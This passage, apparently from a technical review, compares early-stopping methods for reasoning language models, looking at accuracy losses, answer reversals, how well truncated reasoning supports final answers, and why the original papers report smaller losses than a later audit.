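A stopping rule cannot achieve these gains because the oracle needs the answer key. The gains are also partly luck. Someone guessing at random among four options has a 97 percent chance of being right at least once in 12 independent tries. Answers forced from the same trace are not independent, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it still raises the oracle's accuracy. The Qwen3 traces on GPQA averaged 125 lines, and a question counts as correct if the answer forced after any one of those lines is right.

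Counting a correct answer only if the model keeps it removes much of this luck. When Brown and colleagues stopped Qwen3-4B at the first correct answer that stayed correct, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by only 1.4 points. Song and colleagues accepted any correct answer on a related model and found a gain of 4.5 points.

Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck can't explain their result. In their main tests, on models that answer questions about images, harmful overthinking affected 24 percent of the solved free-form questions and 11 percent of the solved multiple-choice ones. Random guessing should produce the opposite pattern, since a guess is much more likely to be right when there are only a few options. The argument is reasonable, but the free-form questions may also be harder.

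Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They took each correct response that a method produced and counted how often other methods, stopping later in the same trace, got the question wrong. Averaged over the five models, this *continuation error* was 3 to 5 percent on the three mathematics benchmarks, which have free-form answers, and 10 to 13 percent on the three multiple-choice ones. The highest value, 20.59 percent, was for R1-Qwen3-8B on HaluEval's yes-or-no questions. The two studies measure different things. Caldarella and colleagues look only at whether a trace that was right at any point ends up wrong, and a long competition trace has hundreds of points at which it could be right.

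### Correct answers that come and go

A model samples its answers at random, so two answers forced from the same point in a trace can differ. A correct answer at one point and a wrong one later may therefore be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues tested for this on some of their models and benchmarks by choosing random stopping points in each trace and generating eight answers at each.

Suppose the model answers correctly 4, 7 and 5 times out of 8 at three successive points. The only drop is from 7 to 5, which is 25 percentage points, or 8.3 when averaged over the three possible pairs of points. The researchers then fit the closest curve that never falls, here 4, 6 and 6 out of 8, and simulate answers from it. The simulated answers also show drops, but only by chance. The difference between the observed and simulated drops is the excess over chance.

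The excess averaged 1.17 percentage points and peaked at 3.56, for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA. Reasoning therefore sometimes turns a correct answer into a wrong one, but the effect is small when averaged over all pairs of stopping points. Overall, accuracy rises with longer reasoning.

Stopping too early was the most common of the three types of failed stop (too early, collapse and noisy trace) for most methods, especially TERMINATOR, Thought Calibration, Dynasor and CoDE-Stop. It made up a smaller share of failures for DEER, EntroCut and Answer Convergence. Collapses and noisy traces were rarer, but methods often failed when they occurred. The number of noisy traces depends on the cutoff that defines them, and the researchers found no natural value for it.

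Reversals in the noisy traces are a problem for rules based on repeated answers. The researchers examined 56 reversals, points where a forced answer changed between right and wrong. In 23 of them, the answer the model had written in its trace did not change, so a rule that tracks the written answer would detect nothing unusual. The model explicitly switched answers in only two, both in the same trace.

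They also compared 38 passages around points where a correct answer became wrong with 38 stable passages from the same traces. The model was checking or repeating an existing solution in 25 of the stable passages and 14 of the others. New lines of thought seem riskier than checks, but the samples are small, and people annotated them with help from an AI model.

#### Why ThinkBrake lost AIME problems

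Song and colleagues report that ThinkBrake, which stops when the end-of-thinking marker is nearly as likely as the next word, lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 77.1 to 67.2 percent on AIME 2024 and from 76.2 to 62.8 percent on AIME 2025. The hindsight oracle succeeded on 16 problems where ThinkBrake failed, and ThinkBrake had stopped before the oracle on only two of them. Song and colleagues conclude that the losses came from flawed reasoning after the first correct answer, not from stopping too soon.

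That can't be the whole explanation, because full reasoning contains the same flawed passages and still scored 10 to 13 points higher. On at least some of these problems, ThinkBrake must have stopped the model after it had found the right answer and lost it, but before it could find it again.

Stopping on repeated answers can also reduce accuracy. When Caldarella and colleagues stopped their image models after five identical answers in a row, the traces became about half as long and accuracy fell from 66.5 to 64.3 percent. They also report that harmful overthinking rose from 10.1 to 18.4 percent. That increase is doubtful. Accuracy plus harmful overthinking is the share of questions on which the model reaches the right answer at some point, and cutting traces short can't raise that share, yet here it rises from 76.6 to 82.7 percent. The fall in accuracy doesn't depend on this calculation.

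#### How a correct answer gets lost

Caldarella and colleagues used another model, Qwen3.6-35B, to label the errors in 4,842 cases of harmful overthinking on image questions by comparing the last correct point in each trace with the end. Most errors were misread images or faulty logic, and calculation errors were not the most common type for any combination of model and benchmark. In one question about a food chain, the model being tested first answered correctly that krill would decrease if the gulls disappeared. It then changed its answer to herring, even though it wrote in its explanation that herring would increase.

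### Whether the shortened reasoning supports the answer

A model stopped early can still answer correctly when its shortened trace doesn't contain enough reasoning to justify the answer. This matters to anyone who reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer, but not to a user who only needs the result.

Nguyen and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, score how well the reasoning before the stop supports the final answer, on a scale from 10 to 100. They tested DEER, EntroCut, the DTSR variant and TERMINATOR with four models on four benchmarks. Among correct answers, the shortened reasoning scored lower than full reasoning in 63 of 64 comparisons. The exception was TERMINATOR with Qwen3.5-9B on GPQA, which scored 2.8 points higher.

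The loss varies widely. On GPQA, DEER lowered gpt-oss-20b's score from 85.2 to 66.3 but Qwen3.5-4B's only from 93.9 to 90.3. On TruthfulQA, every method lost at least 9.8 points with every model. TERMINATOR lost 73 points with Qwen3.5-4B, which suggests that it often stopped before the model had written any real argument.

An automated judge is weak evidence here. It scores only the visible text, which may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer, and it may mark down a shorter argument just for having fewer steps. With gpt-oss-20b and full reasoning on LiveCodeBench, the judge gave an average of 77.2 to the reasoning behind wrong programs and 88.4 to the reasoning behind correct ones, so it rated much of the faulty reasoning highly. Each method also gets different questions right, so the samples of correct answers differ between methods.

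Some of the weakness exists without early stopping. Among outputs that scored below 50, the judge found that the reasoning contradicted the final answer in 49 percent with full reasoning and 54 percent with DEER. Stopping early most clearly increased missing steps, which accounted for 36 percent of the weak outputs with full reasoning and 72 percent with TERMINATOR.

### Why the original papers report smaller losses

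The audit reports much larger accuracy losses than the papers that introduced the methods. The table gives the lowest and highest change in average accuracy across models, in percentage points. The audit figures are for mathematics and science.

| Method | Original paper | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| DEER, first version | +1.7 to +5.7 | −11.6 to −3.1 |
| DTSR | −0.9 to +0.4 | −28.2 to −1.8 |
| CoDE-Stop | −5.2 to −1.5 | −27.0 to −3.3 |

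#### Changed settings

Differences in settings probably explain most of the gap for CoDE-Stop and DTSR. Hosseini and colleagues adjusted the limit on CoDE-Stop's degeneration score for each model and benchmark, from 0.9 for the Qwen3 models on GSM8K to 90.7 for a distilled Llama model on AIME. The audit used 1.0 for every model and benchmark.

An unstable check adds 1 to the score when it occurs, because its weight is log(1) + 1. With a limit of 1.0, a single unstable check ends the reasoning. A fall in confidence from 0.70 to 0.60 is enough to do this, and that is often when further reasoning is most needed. The audit set the confidence threshold to 0.95 for both CoDE-Stop and DEER, so the limit of 1.0 probably accounts for most of the 17-point gap between them on gpt-oss-20b.

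DTSR stops only when the model rates its own reasoning at 100 out of 100. The audit used a threshold of 80, although *When Is Thinking Enough?* had warned against thresholds below 100. The audit also asked for the rating within the running trace instead of in a new prompt, so that it could reuse the cache. This change had little effect on accuracy in the original tests.

The changes to DEER are smaller. Nguyen and colleagues do not list among their settings DEER's extra condition for Qwen3 models, that the model must write the end-of-thinking marker itself. They also checked whether to stop at every "but", which gives an overconfident model more opportunities to stop. Both changes may contribute to DEER's 11.6-point loss with Qwen3.5-4B, the largest among the five models. They explain less of its 5.1-point loss with gpt-oss-20b.

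Changed settings can also improve a method's results. Answer Convergence lost 8 points of accuracy on average in the audit, which waited for ten identical answers at intervals of 128 tokens. It lost between 15 and 27 points when Hosseini and colleagues reran it on four models. An operator who copies a published threshold to a new model may likewise lose more or less accuracy than was reported.

#### Older models and easier benchmarks

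Yang and colleagues first tested DEER on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Part of the accuracy gain probably came from answering before the token cap. Small benchmarks also had a large influence on the averages. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the reported gain of 1.7 points is an average over four benchmarks, including a gain of 10 points on AIME 2024, which is three problems out of 30. The model lost an average of 1.2 points on the other three benchmarks. Yang and colleagues still reported gains when they later tested more models and benchmarks.

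Stopping early loses little accuracy on easy benchmarks because the model settles on the right answer early. With CoDE-Stop, Qwen3-14B lost 0.9 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500, but 7.7 on AIME and 11.0 on GPQA. An average over mostly easy benchmarks would therefore understate the loss on hard ones. Three of the audit's five mathematics and science benchmarks are the harder AIME, GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

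#### Uncounted checks

Not counting the tokens in trial answers exaggerates a method's saving but doesn't affect its accuracy, so it explains none of the gap in the table. It also makes little difference for DEER. With Qwen3-4B, Hosseini and colleagues measured an average of 6,176 reasoning tokens for DEER without the trial answers and 6,294 with them.

The difference is much larger for methods that check at every sentence. Answer Convergence used 2,051 tokens without its checks and 3,191 with them. Think or Not, which estimates uncertainty from several candidate answers at each sentence, used 6,595 tokens without its checks, about a fifth fewer than the 8,344 for full reasoning. With its checks it used 11,668, or 40 percent more than full reasoning.
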